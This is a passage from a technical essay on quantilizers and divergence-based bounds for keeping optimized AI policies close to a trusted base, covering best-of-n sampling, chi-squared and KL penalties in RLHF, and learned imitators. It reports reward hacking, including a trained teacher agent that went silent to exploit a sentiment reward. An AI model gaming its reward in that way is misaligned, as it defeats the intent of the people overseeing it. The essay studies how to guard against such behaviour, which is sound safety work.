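At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the limit is approximately log(20)/n, or 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and that drug regulators now require it for side effects that nobody saw in the trials. It also notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has, which is to be expected of an upper limit.

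For a quantilizer the limit becomes Q(A) ≤ 3/(nq). To certify a risk of at most 0.001 at q = 0.01, the owner has to show that P(A) is at most 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 clean trials. A single incident would raise that to about 474,000. With the chi-squared limit, P(A) would have to be about 10⁻⁸, which takes 300 million clean trials. With the KL limit, it would have to be around 10⁻²⁰⁰³, which no conceivable record could establish.

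Testing the quantilizer directly would take only 3,000 clean trials to certify the same bound of 0.001. Where such tests are easy to run and harmless, they are better evidence. But they expose someone to the new policy 3,000 times before anyone knows whether it is safe, and the owner must repeat them for every new score or value of q. A record of the base, by contrast, may already exist, and it can be used for every quantilizer built on that base.

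Bounding the probability of a harm may take far fewer trials if the harm requires several steps in a fixed order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) studies tests that start an AI agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task. If every attempt fails, the number of attempts at each milestone gives an upper bound on the probability of completing the whole task. For a single pass through four milestones, 13 failures at each are enough to certify a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, which takes 52 trials instead of 300,000.

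The saving depends on what they call the transport assumption: whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher in deployment than it was in the test. The test cannot be used to check this. In their example of how the assumption can fail, a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of campaigns, and attempts succeed only when it holds, in which case they always succeed. Tests from fresh starts show a success rate of r at each of two milestones, which suggests a chance of r² of passing both, but the true chance is r. With four milestones and r = 0.056, the certified figure would be 10⁻⁵ and the true one 0.056.

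The rule of three has a similar weakness because it assumes the trials are independent draws from the same base the quantilizer samples. If 300,000 ordinary plans all ran in one calm year, and the catastrophe can happen only in a recession, they provide little more evidence than one trial would.

When the required number of trials is too large to run, one can extrapolate from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of a set of test queries is to elicit an unwanted behaviour, fits an extreme-value distribution to the upper tail, and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. The paper considers only growth in the number of queries, and expresses the hope that past queries will resemble future ones for many kinds of risk. It leaves adaptive checks of the tail's fit to later work. An owner who used this method for the base would be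 relying on the fitted curve where there are no data, and the quantilizer would multiply any error by up to 1/q.

The limit also assumes that the owner would notice every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no adverse events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients. If the owner would notice only one incident in ten, the limit is 30/n, and the number of trials needed rises from 300,000 to three million. Detection matters more for a quantilizer than for a drug trial with a list of suspected side effects, because the guarantee is meant to cover harms that nobody has listed. People must still be able to recognize such a harm once it has happened.

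*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, bounding the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The tester must be able to tell whether an output is a failure and whether its kind is new. For each candidate value u, the method bets that the probability of a new kind of failure is below u. A trial without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + λu, and a trial with one multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1), where λ is the size of the bet. If the probability is u or more, the stake does not grow on average, so a large stake is evidence that the probability is below u. Because the probability falls as testing uncovers more kinds of failure, the method opens a new bet at every trial and combines the bets.

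The resulting limit holds at all times at once, so developers can check it after every trial and stop when it is low enough. The rule of three loses its guarantee if they restart the count after each incident. If P(A) is exactly 10⁻⁵, a run of 300,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of containing no incidents, and anyone who keeps restarting will eventually get such a run. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues obtained tighter limits than those from a standard estimator that they had corrected for repeated checking.

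Their limit carries over to a quantilizer. Once testing of the base has stopped, "a failure of a kind not in the record" is a fixed event, so if its base probability is at most r, its probability under the quantilizer is at most r/q. Failures already in the record need separate treatment because the quantilizer can make them more likely too.

For a cost that varies in size, the owner needs a limit on its mean and not only on its frequency. A ceiling makes this possible. If costs lie between 0 and B and n independent trials have an average cost of m̂, then with 95% confidence

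E_P[c] ≤ m̂ + B√(log(20)/(2n)).

In the shop, B is 20. An average harm of 1.9 across 1,000 recorded ordinary plans puts the base distribution's mean harm below 2.7 and the 0.4-quantilizer's expected cost below 6.7.

Without a ceiling on the cost, no record of trials can put an upper limit on the mean. A plan with a base probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the mean, and a record of a million trials has a 99.9 percent chance of not containing it. A record can't limit higher moments either, because the sample variance is finite even when the true variance is infinite. The owner has to get the ceiling, or the shape of the tail, from something other than the record, such as the amount of money the assistant can spend or the most a court could award.

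## Choosing the policy that each bound favours

A limit on the hidden cost also determines which policy has the best guarantee. With U and c in the same units, it is the policy that maximizes

E_Q[U] − (the highest E_Q[c] that the limit allows).

The second term penalizes moving away from the base. If the owner knows only that the mean cost is at most k, the penalty is k times the largest density ratio w. If the owner knows that (E_P[c^p])^(1/p) is at most K, the penalty is K‖w‖_α, with α = p/(p − 1). If the owner knows that log E_P[exp(λc)] is at most L, the penalty is (KL(Q‖P) + L)/λ. A commenter on Gillen's post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* observes that almost every way of keeping a policy near its base is optimal for some worst-case problem. The choice therefore depends on which problem matches what the owner knows.

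Pick a score ν and suppose that the hidden cost is the excess over it, c = max(0, U − ν). Then no action, and therefore no policy, is worth more than ν. If this cost is consistent with what the owner knows, no policy can guarantee more than ν. The lowest such ν is the one at which this cost equals the limit.

### Knowing only the mean: a quantilizer

For a limit k on the mean, this ν satisfies

E_P[max(0, U − ν)] = k.

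Let the policy be P restricted to the actions that score above ν, which is a q-quantilizer with q = P(U > ν). The scores of these actions exceed ν by k/q on average, so E_Q[U] = ν + k/q. Subtracting the penalty k/q leaves a guaranteed value of ν, and no policy has a higher guaranteed value.

Taylor's original optimality result concerns a fixed cap: among all policies with w ≤ 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility. To prove it, let w_q be the quantilizer's density ratio and t its threshold score. Then

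(w_q − w)(U − t) ≥ 0 for every action,

because w_q is 1/q above the threshold and 0 below it. Both ratios average 1 under P, so t drops out when we take the average, leaving E_P[w_q U] ≥ E_P[w U]. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

Varying q gives the best available trade-offs between expected utility and the cost guarantee, as Carey explains in *when to use quantilization*. The best q comes from starting with the highest-scoring plan and adding the next-highest as long as it scores more than the current guaranteed value. For the shop, with k = 1.9, the subscriptions alone guarantee 10 − 38 = −28. Adding the bundles raises this to −1.75, adding later closing raises it to 2.3, and adding the discount week raises it to 2.56. The new paint scores only 1, so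 adding it would lower the guarantee. The best choice is therefore q = 0.8, which guarantees slightly more than the base's 2.25 and much more than the 0.4-quantilizer's 1.625.

The same rule determines when each extreme policy has the best guarantee. Copying the base does if k is at least E_P[U] minus the lowest score, a difference of 3.15 for the shop. Pure optimization, which for the shop means always choosing the subscriptions, does if k is at most 0.05 × (10 − 7) = 0.15. Carey rules out pure optimization for essentially every positive k, but this holds only if the best action has negligible base probability.

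For a base with many plans, let U be uniform on [0, 1] and k = 0.005. The top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives k/q² = 1/2, or q = √(2k) = 0.1. The expected utility is then 0.95, the penalty is 0.05 and the guaranteed value is 0.90. Copying the base guarantees 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495.

Underestimating k lowers the guaranteed value more than overestimating it does. If the true limit is 0.005 but the owner uses 0.045, q rises to 0.3 and the guaranteed value falls from 0.90 to 0.83. If the true limit is 0.045 but the owner uses 0.005, the guaranteed value falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A ninefold error like this is plausible if k comes from theory. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16 percent on the error of a digit classifier whose estimated error is 1.8 percent.

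Taylor also posed the problem in terms of Goodhart's law, where U is an estimate of the true utility V and we know only that the average of |U − V| under the base is at most k. In the worst case V never exceeds U, because underestimating V would use up part of k without hurting the policy. U − V is therefore a non-negative cost with a mean of at most k, and the solution is the same quantilizer. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when the guaranteed value is positive.

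### Knowing more about the tail: powers and exponentials

For a limit K on the p-th moment, we maximize E_P[wU] − K‖w‖_α subject to E_P[w] = 1. Let ν be the multiplier for this constraint. Differentiating with respect to w(a) gives the first-order condition

U(a) − K · (w(a)/‖w‖_α)^(α−1) = ν wherever w(a) > 0,

and U(a) ≤ ν wherever w(a) = 0. Solving for the density ratio,

w(a) = ‖w‖_α · (max(0, U(a) − ν)/K)^(1/(α−1)).

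Taking the α-norm of both sides shows that E_P[max(0, U − ν)^p] = K^p, so this is the same ν as in the argument about the worst cost. Multiplying the first-order condition by w and averaging shows that the policy guarantees ν.

At α = 2, the density ratio is zero up to ν and rises linearly above it. As α grows, the exponent 1/(α − 1) falls toward zero and the density ratio approaches that of the quantilizer, which is zero up to ν and the same for every action above it.

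As α falls to 1, the exponent grows without limit. To see the exponential form emerge, replace K‖w‖_α by the penalty β(E_P[w^α] − 1)/(α(α − 1)), which gives the same family of policies and tends to β times KL. Its first-order condition is βw^(α−1)/(α − 1) = U − ν wherever w is positive. Writing ν as μ − β/(α − 1) turns this into

w = (1 + (α − 1)(U − μ)/β)^(1/(α−1)),

which tends to exp((U − μ)/β).

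The KL penalty gives this exponential directly. The derivative of E_P[w log w]/λ is (log w + 1)/λ, so the first-order condition is log w = λU + constant. The solution is the exponentially tilted policy with β = 1/λ, and its guaranteed value is (log E_P[exp(λU)] − L)/λ.

The table compares the policies when U is still uniform on [0, 1] and the hidden cost is exponentially distributed with mean 0.005 under the base. In each row, the owner knows only the stated fact about this cost.

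| Known about the cost | Density ratio of the best policy | Largest w | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | constant above 0.900 | 10 | 0.900 |
| Moment of order 4/3 | (U − 0.925)^(1/3), rescaled | 18 | 0.925 |
| Moment of order 2 | U − 0.947, rescaled | 38 | 0.947 |
| Moment of order 6 | (U − 0.964)^5, rescaled | 167 | 0.964 |
| Exponential moment at λ = 170 | exp(170U), rescaled | 170 | 0.959 |

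The more the owner knows about the tail, the more the policy can concentrate on the highest scores. The guarantee in the last row is slightly lower than in the row before it, partly because the KL penalty allows negative costs. If the cost cannot be negative, the best policy for an exponential moment also drops every action that scores below ν, but this raises the guarantee by only about 0.001 in this example.

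If the owner knows the whole distribution of costs, the best policy is again a quantilizer. In the worst case, the highest costs fall on the actions with the largest density ratios. When the base spreads over very many plans, we need to consider only policies whose density ratio never falls as the score rises. Each of these is a mixture of quantilizers, and its expected utility and worst-case cost are averages of theirs, so one of those quantilizers does at least as well as the mixture. For the exponential cost, the costliest fraction q of the base has a mean cost of 0.005 × (1 + log(1/q)), the best q is 0.01, and the guaranteed value is 0.967.

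### Whether to cut off the top

Under all these policies, the highest-scoring action has a density ratio at least as large as that of any other action. A common objection is that the highest scores are the most suspect, so a policy should sample from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile instead of the top tenth.

A limit on the mean cost does not imply this, because the harm could still lie anywhere, including entirely between those two percentiles. With U uniform and k = 0.005, the trimmed policy has an expected utility of 0.945 and a density ratio of 1/0.09, so it guarantees 0.945 − 0.056 = 0.889, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

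Trimming can be right if the owner knows something about where U errs. Suppose that scores above 0.99 may be too high by 0.2, in addition to a hidden cost averaging at most 0.005. The owner should subtract 0.2 from those scores before ranking the plans. The best quantilizer then keeps only the plans with original scores from 0.89 to 0.99 and guarantees a value of 0.89.

Gillen gets a similar result from a different kind of limit. In his model, the agent has a probability distribution over each policy's true utility. Under the base, the average negative log density that these distributions assign to the true utilities is at most B. Where a distribution is wide, a much lower true utility reduces the log density only a little, so the limit offers little protection. In his numerical examples, the best choice sometimes excludes the policies with the highest estimates because those estimates are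 too noisy. A commenter argues that the result must still be the base restricted to a subset and rescaled, since otherwise one could move probability from the policy with the lowest score to better ones that have not reached the cap.

A known distribution of errors can also make the highest-scoring actions unattractive, even without assuming a worst case. Let V be standard normal, and let U equal V except that, one time in a thousand, a faulty measurement adds an error drawn uniformly between −50 and 50. The higher the score, the more likely it is to be faulty. The average V among actions with a given U peaks at about 3.7, near U = 4, and falls to about 0.65 at U = 5. An owner who trusted this model should take an action with a score near 4, without randomizing. But if faults were ten times as common, the average V at that score would be only about 2.3. The best cut-off is therefore sensitive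 to the rate of rare errors, which is hard to measure.

### Chi-squared penalties in training

The KL penalty in RLHF corresponds to knowing an exponential moment of the error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead assume that the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, and derive a chi-squared penalty from this.

Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base, and call the proxy S and the true reward T. We can write S = rT + √(1 − r²) · Z, where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with T. The centred chi-squared bound limits E_Q[Z] to √χ², so

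E_Q[T] ≥ (E_Q[S] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The policy is certain to improve on the base if the gain in the proxy exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). For a proxy that is uniform under the base, a 0.1-quantilizer meets this condition only if r is above 0.85. A policy whose density ratio rises linearly from 0 at the lowest score to 2 at the highest meets it for every positive r, though the guaranteed gain is small when r is small.

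This guarantee can fail to cover rare catastrophes because nobody can measure r accurately from a short record without any catastrophes in it. Suppose r is 0.8 for ordinary outcomes, but one action in a million also leads to a loss of 10,000 ordinary standard deviations, regardless of the proxy. The loss raises the standard deviation of the true reward tenfold and lowers r to about 0.08. A sample of 10,000 base actions would have a 99 percent chance of containing no such loss, in which case it would still show a correlation of about 0.8.

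Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties in a small gridworld and four realistic tasks: controlling autonomous cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to simulated patients and training a language model with RLHF. In the RLHF task, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The penalties compared either the actions chosen in each state or the occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For RLHF, the two comparisons are equivalent.

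The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
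| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy alone. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less clear. It is large in the gridworld, but in RLHF it is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. When the penalties compared only the states the policies reached, KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic and traffic tasks. For insulin, switching from action to occupancy penalties mattered far more than changing the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer would not have, but they report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work well over a wider range of weights,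 which would help in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the worst-case problem exactly for every true reward with correlation r. In the notation above, their bound is

E_Q[T] ≥ r E_Q[S] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_Q[S]²).

The new bound follows from splitting T, rather than S, into a correlated and an uncorrelated part. It is never lower than the earlier bound, but both are positive under the same condition. The new bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it cannot show that a policy is safe when the earlier bound could not.

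Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, as expected, since their method optimizes the worst case directly. They also report higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. In a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst-case reward shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

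Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive a chi-squared penalty with a different argument. They study a language model trained on a fixed set of human preferences between responses from the base model. With limited data, the learned reward can be wrong about responses that the base model rarely produces. If we treat this error as the cost, fitting the reward to data from the base model can limit the error's mean square under that model. By the second-moment bound, the average error under a new policy is then at most the square root of the product of that mean square and E_P[w²], where E_P[w²] = 1 + χ².

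Huang and colleagues call E_P[w²] a coverage coefficient. Their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, and the amount of data it needs depends on that policy's coefficient. Methods without this guarantee usually need an amount that depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is bounded and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards.

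The method changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. DPO represents the reward, up to a constant, as β log w. Adding half of a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty changes the first-order condition to

U = β(w + log w) + constant.

When the density ratio w is large, w dominates log w, so w grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. When w is small, log w dominates and keeps w above zero.

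## Measuring how far a real policy has moved from its base

All the bounds so far took the divergence between the policy and the base as given. An owner can estimate the KL divergence from a sample of the policy's actions, but cannot reliably estimate the largest density ratio this way, because the action with that ratio may never appear in the sample. To rely on a cap on w, the owner has to build the policy so that w cannot exceed it.

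### What a sample of actions shows

KL is the average of log w under the policy, so it can be estimated by sampling actions from Q and averaging log Q(a) − log P(a). This is easy with language models, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which both models provide. The sampled actions don't have to be carried out, so harmful ones do no damage during the test.

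The other divergences of finite order are also logarithms of averages under Q, since E_P[w^α] = E_Q[w^(α−1)]. But the higher the order, the more the average depends on rare actions with large ratios. For example, the earlier policy causes the catastrophe once in a thousand decisions instead of once in a million. A sample of 100 of its actions has a 90 percent chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case every action in it has a ratio of 0.999.

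| Quantity | True value | Estimate from such a sample |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0059 | −0.0010 |
| Chi-squared | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The KL estimate is off by only 0.007 nats, while the largest ratio is off by a factor of 1,000. Even the KL error matters, because it exceeds 0.0059 nats, the limit that keeps the risk of this catastrophe to 0.001. A search for actions with large ratios can prove that a policy breaks a cap, but a failed search doesn't prove that the cap holds.

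A language model also has a different distribution for every prompt, so the average KL over test prompts can be low even when the divergence on one of them is large.

### A cap that the policy seldom breaks

A sample can show that large ratios are rare, and for costs with a ceiling that is often enough. Suppose costs lie between 0 and B, and pick any cap γ. Since w ≤ γ + max(0, w − γ), multiplying by c and averaging under P gives

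E_Q[c] ≤ γE_P[c] + B·E_γ, where E_γ = E_P[max(0, w − γ)].

E_γ is the hockey-stick divergence, which Liu and colleagues use in the same way to bound the probability of an event. It is also an average under the policy:

E_γ = E_Q[max(0, 1 − γ/w)].

The quantity inside this average lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme ratios cannot dominate the estimate. E_γ is also never larger than Q(w > γ), the probability that the policy breaks the cap. An older inequality uses that probability in place of E_γ. Liu and colleagues point out that the older inequality depends only on how often the ratio exceeds γ, while theirs also depends on how far the ratio exceeds it.

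For example, suppose a policy is a 0.1-quantilizer except that once in 10,000 decisions it takes the highest-scoring plan, which has a base probability of one in a billion. Its largest density ratio is about 100,000. If the base's mean hidden cost is 50 dollars and no plan costs more than 100,000 dollars, the max-divergence bound is about five million dollars, far above the most any plan can cost. With γ = 10, E_γ is about 0.0001, and the bound based on it is about 10 × 50 + 0.0001 × 100,000 = 510 dollars.

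An owner who doesn't know how a policy works can get such a bound from samples. If none of 30,000 draws has a ratio above 10, the rule of three puts Q(w > 10) below 0.0001 with 95 percent confidence, which gives the same 510 dollars.

When w is known for each action, the owner can also enforce the cap. Draw an action from the policy and keep it with probability min(1, γ/w). Otherwise, discard it and draw one from the base. The kept draws give each action a probability of min(Q(a), γP(a)), and the chance of falling back on the base is exactly E_γ. The filtered policy therefore has a largest ratio of at most γ + E_γ, and the bound

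E[c] ≤ (γ + E_γ) · E_P[c]

holds for its expected cost even if costs have no ceiling. In the example, the filter changes one decision in 10,000 and lowers the largest ratio from 100,000 to about 10. The log-probabilities must describe how the policy actually samples, including any temperature setting or truncation.

### Choosing among draws from the base

Best-of-n sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of n draws from the base, has the same cost guarantee as a 1/n-quantilizer, as shown earlier. It also has the same cap of n on the density ratio, because an action a can be chosen only if it is drawn, and by the union bound this has probability at most nP(a).

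This argument doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen, so the cap n applies to every rule for picking one of n draws. If the number of draws is random, the cap is its average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The paper's formula for the density has a maximum of μ + 1, equal to this cap.

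Drawing N actions from the base policy and picking one at random from the best k makes no action more than N/k times as likely as it was under the base policy. With 1,000 draws and k = 10, that limit is 100. This is a practical substitute for a 0.01-quantilizer, and its guarantee doesn't depend on estimating the threshold score correctly.

The exact probabilities for best-of-n appear in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If F(a) is the base probability of scoring no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the probability of scoring strictly lower, then Q(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n. With continuous scores, let u be an action's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Then w = n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under Q is −1/n, so

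KL(Q‖P) = log n + (n − 1)·E_Q[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The table compares taking the best of 100 samples with three quantilizers. One can sample from a quantilizer by drawing from the base until a draw's score reaches the threshold, which takes 1/q draws on average.

| Policy | Mean rank | KL | Order 2 | Largest ratio | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 100 | 100 |
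| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 100 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 0.990 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 50 | 50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.027 | 0.987 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 37 | 37 |

The 0.02-quantilizer achieves the same mean rank as best-of-100 with half the largest ratio and half the draws, but a higher KL. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is the better method because they judge both by KL, though they acknowledge that drawing until a sample passes a threshold uses computation more efficiently. The quantilizer is better for an owner who knows only the mean of a hidden cost.

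Counting draws also makes it possible to estimate a quantilizer's KL without log-probabilities. If the M-th draw is the first to reach a threshold fixed in advance, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) has expected value exactly log(1/q). For a quantilizer, log(1/q) is also the max-divergence, so the same sum estimates the max-divergence, which a sample of density ratios could not do.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact KL of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If the base has just two outputs, each with probability 1/2, the KL never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. When no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for long, varied texts, but already loose at n = 20 for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" Because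 the formula never underestimates the KL, a cost guarantee that uses it remains valid.

When the owner knows the whole distribution of costs, best-of-n also has a bound that corresponds to the worst-fraction mean. The winner's cost is at most the largest of the n costs, so its mean cost is at most the mean of that largest cost. For the heavy-tailed cost and n = 100, this bound is about 58, slightly below the bound of 65 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

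### When more draws make the result worse

The cap limits harm, but it doesn't ensure that a larger n improves the outcome. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and used a small reward model to select one of n answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

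Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtract a penalty from the score where its predictions are poor. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at n = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, the penalty alone reached 22.1 percent, and adding the reward model's scores lowered this to 11.0 percent. The method still picks one of 512 draws, so w is still capped at 512. Its gains come from an assumption about where the scores are wrong, and a guarantee for an arbitrary hidden cost cannot depend on that assumption.

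The second-moment bound helps explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error under the base is ε². For best-of-n with continuous scores, E_P[w²] = n²/(2n − 1), which is at most n, so the average error of the chosen answer can grow with n, but to no more than ε√n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in some cases the shortfall from a good policy grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors.

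The number of draws needed depends on how well the base covers good answers. If a good policy has a largest density ratio of C, roughly C draws are enough, and the shortfall can be proportional to ε. If only the average ratio under the good policy is small, the shortfall of best-of-n may shrink no faster than ε^(2/3), even with the best n. Ignoring constants, the shortfall at ε = 0.001 would then be 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues achieve the better rate with a chi-squared penalty, which they apply by accepting or rejecting draws from the base, without training.

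In the experiments, the quality of the reward model mattered more than the choice of method. With 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K and the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base, while the new method at its best setting left accuracy about the same. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percent.

The usual advice for best-of-n sampling is to stop increasing n when true performance starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues support this with a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 4, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The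 theorem holds if true quality, as a function of score, changes direction at most once. Finding the best n also requires measurements of the true reward, which are not available for a harm that nobody has written down.

### Ratio caps for exponentially tilted policies

The exponentially tilted policy, the optimum under a KL penalty, has the density ratio

w(a) = exp(U(a)/β) / E_P[exp(U/β)].

If the scores span a range R, the ratio is at most exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. The ratio comes close to this cap only if nearly all the base's actions have the lowest score and a few very rare ones have the highest. By Jensen's inequality, the denominator is at least exp(E_P[U]/β), so knowing the mean score gives a lower cap. With scores from 0 to 1 and a mean of 0.5, that cap is exp(5), or about 148. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the largest ratio is about 10.

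These figures apply to the exact tilted policy, which is hard to sample from. Khalaf and colleagues explain that computing its next-token probabilities would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. An alternative is to draw complete texts from the base and accept each with probability proportional to w, but the average number of draws equals the largest density ratio, which can be as high as exp(R/β). The chi-squared policy has a lower limit, which Huang and colleagues give as a computational advantage. Its density ratio, max(0, U − ν)/β for some threshold ν, never exceeds 1 + R/β, or 11 in this example, however the scores are distributed.

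Khalaf and colleagues designed best-of-Poisson to approximate tilting with little computation. When scores are uniform and the two policies have the same mean score, their KL divergences from the base differ by at most 0.007.

A language model trained with a KL penalty only approximates the tilted policy, and its density ratio to the base can still exceed exp(R/β) on some texts. Filtering the model's output by this ratio gives a cap that the value of β does not.

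### Errors in a learned base

So far the base has been a distribution that the owner can sample from. Often the distribution that the owner really trusts is that of human demonstrators, such as experienced shop managers, and the base P is a model that has learned to predict them. Write H for the demonstrators' distribution. Density ratios multiply, Q/H = (Q/P) · (P/H), so max-divergences add:

D_∞(Q‖H) ≤ D_∞(Q‖P) + D_∞(P‖H).

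If the model is at most three times as likely as the managers to produce any given plan, a 0.1-quantilizer built on the model is at most 30 times as likely as the managers to produce it.

KL has no such rule, as *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple example. In terms of the shop, suppose the managers never sell customers' data, one in a thousand of the model's plans includes selling it, and the policy is identical to the model. Then KL(Q‖P) is zero and KL(H‖P) is about 0.001, but KL(Q‖H) is infinite.

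Predictive training lowers KL(H‖P), which mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what the demonstrators do. A model with KL(H‖P) = ε can still put up to 1 − exp(−ε) of its probability on things they never do. At ε = 0.01 that is about one percent, which a 0.1-quantilizer could raise to ten percent. For a 500-token text with 0.01 nats of divergence per token, ε is 5 and the limit is 99 percent.

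A ratio cap on the model's error would make KL usable again. Since KL(Q‖H) = KL(Q‖P) + E_Q[log(P/H)],

KL(Q‖H) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + D_∞(P‖H).

But nobody can compute P/H for human demonstrators, because their probabilities are unknown. The owner could instead treat the model as the trusted base and check its outputs directly. The bound then no longer includes the error P/H, but the managers' good record no longer counts as evidence about the base's mean cost.

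Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal learner would be a poor base for a capable agent. Their imitator starts with every computable model of the demonstrator, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits, and updates on the demonstrator's record. The agent then maximizes an imperfect utility, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole future.

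Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until this event and then pursues nearly maximal utility. The second model's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the utility function, the event and the target level of utility. Both models fit the record equally well, so the imitator must leave at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its weight on models that switch. The agent can therefore switch to near-maximal utility with a KL divergence from the imitator proportional to Δ, even if the demonstrator would never do so. More data hardly helps, because the theorem's limit on this divergence grows with the data only through the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur, which increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

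Changing the divergence would not remove this weakness. In a single decision, if a policy has share s in the imitator's mixture, its density ratio is at most 1/s everywhere. At Δ = 20, the share is about one in a million, so a max-divergence limit of log 10⁶ would also permit the policy. A 0.01-quantilizer would do better because it could raise that behaviour's probability to at most about one in 10,000.

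To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation. The Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's base. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. The trained teachers learned to say nothing. The student's replies then tended to be empty too, and empty replies earn half the maximum reward because they count as neutral.

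The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, further silence added little KL, because the base model itself predicted more of it. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, which is why the paper recommends that developers watch total KL rather than KL per token. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

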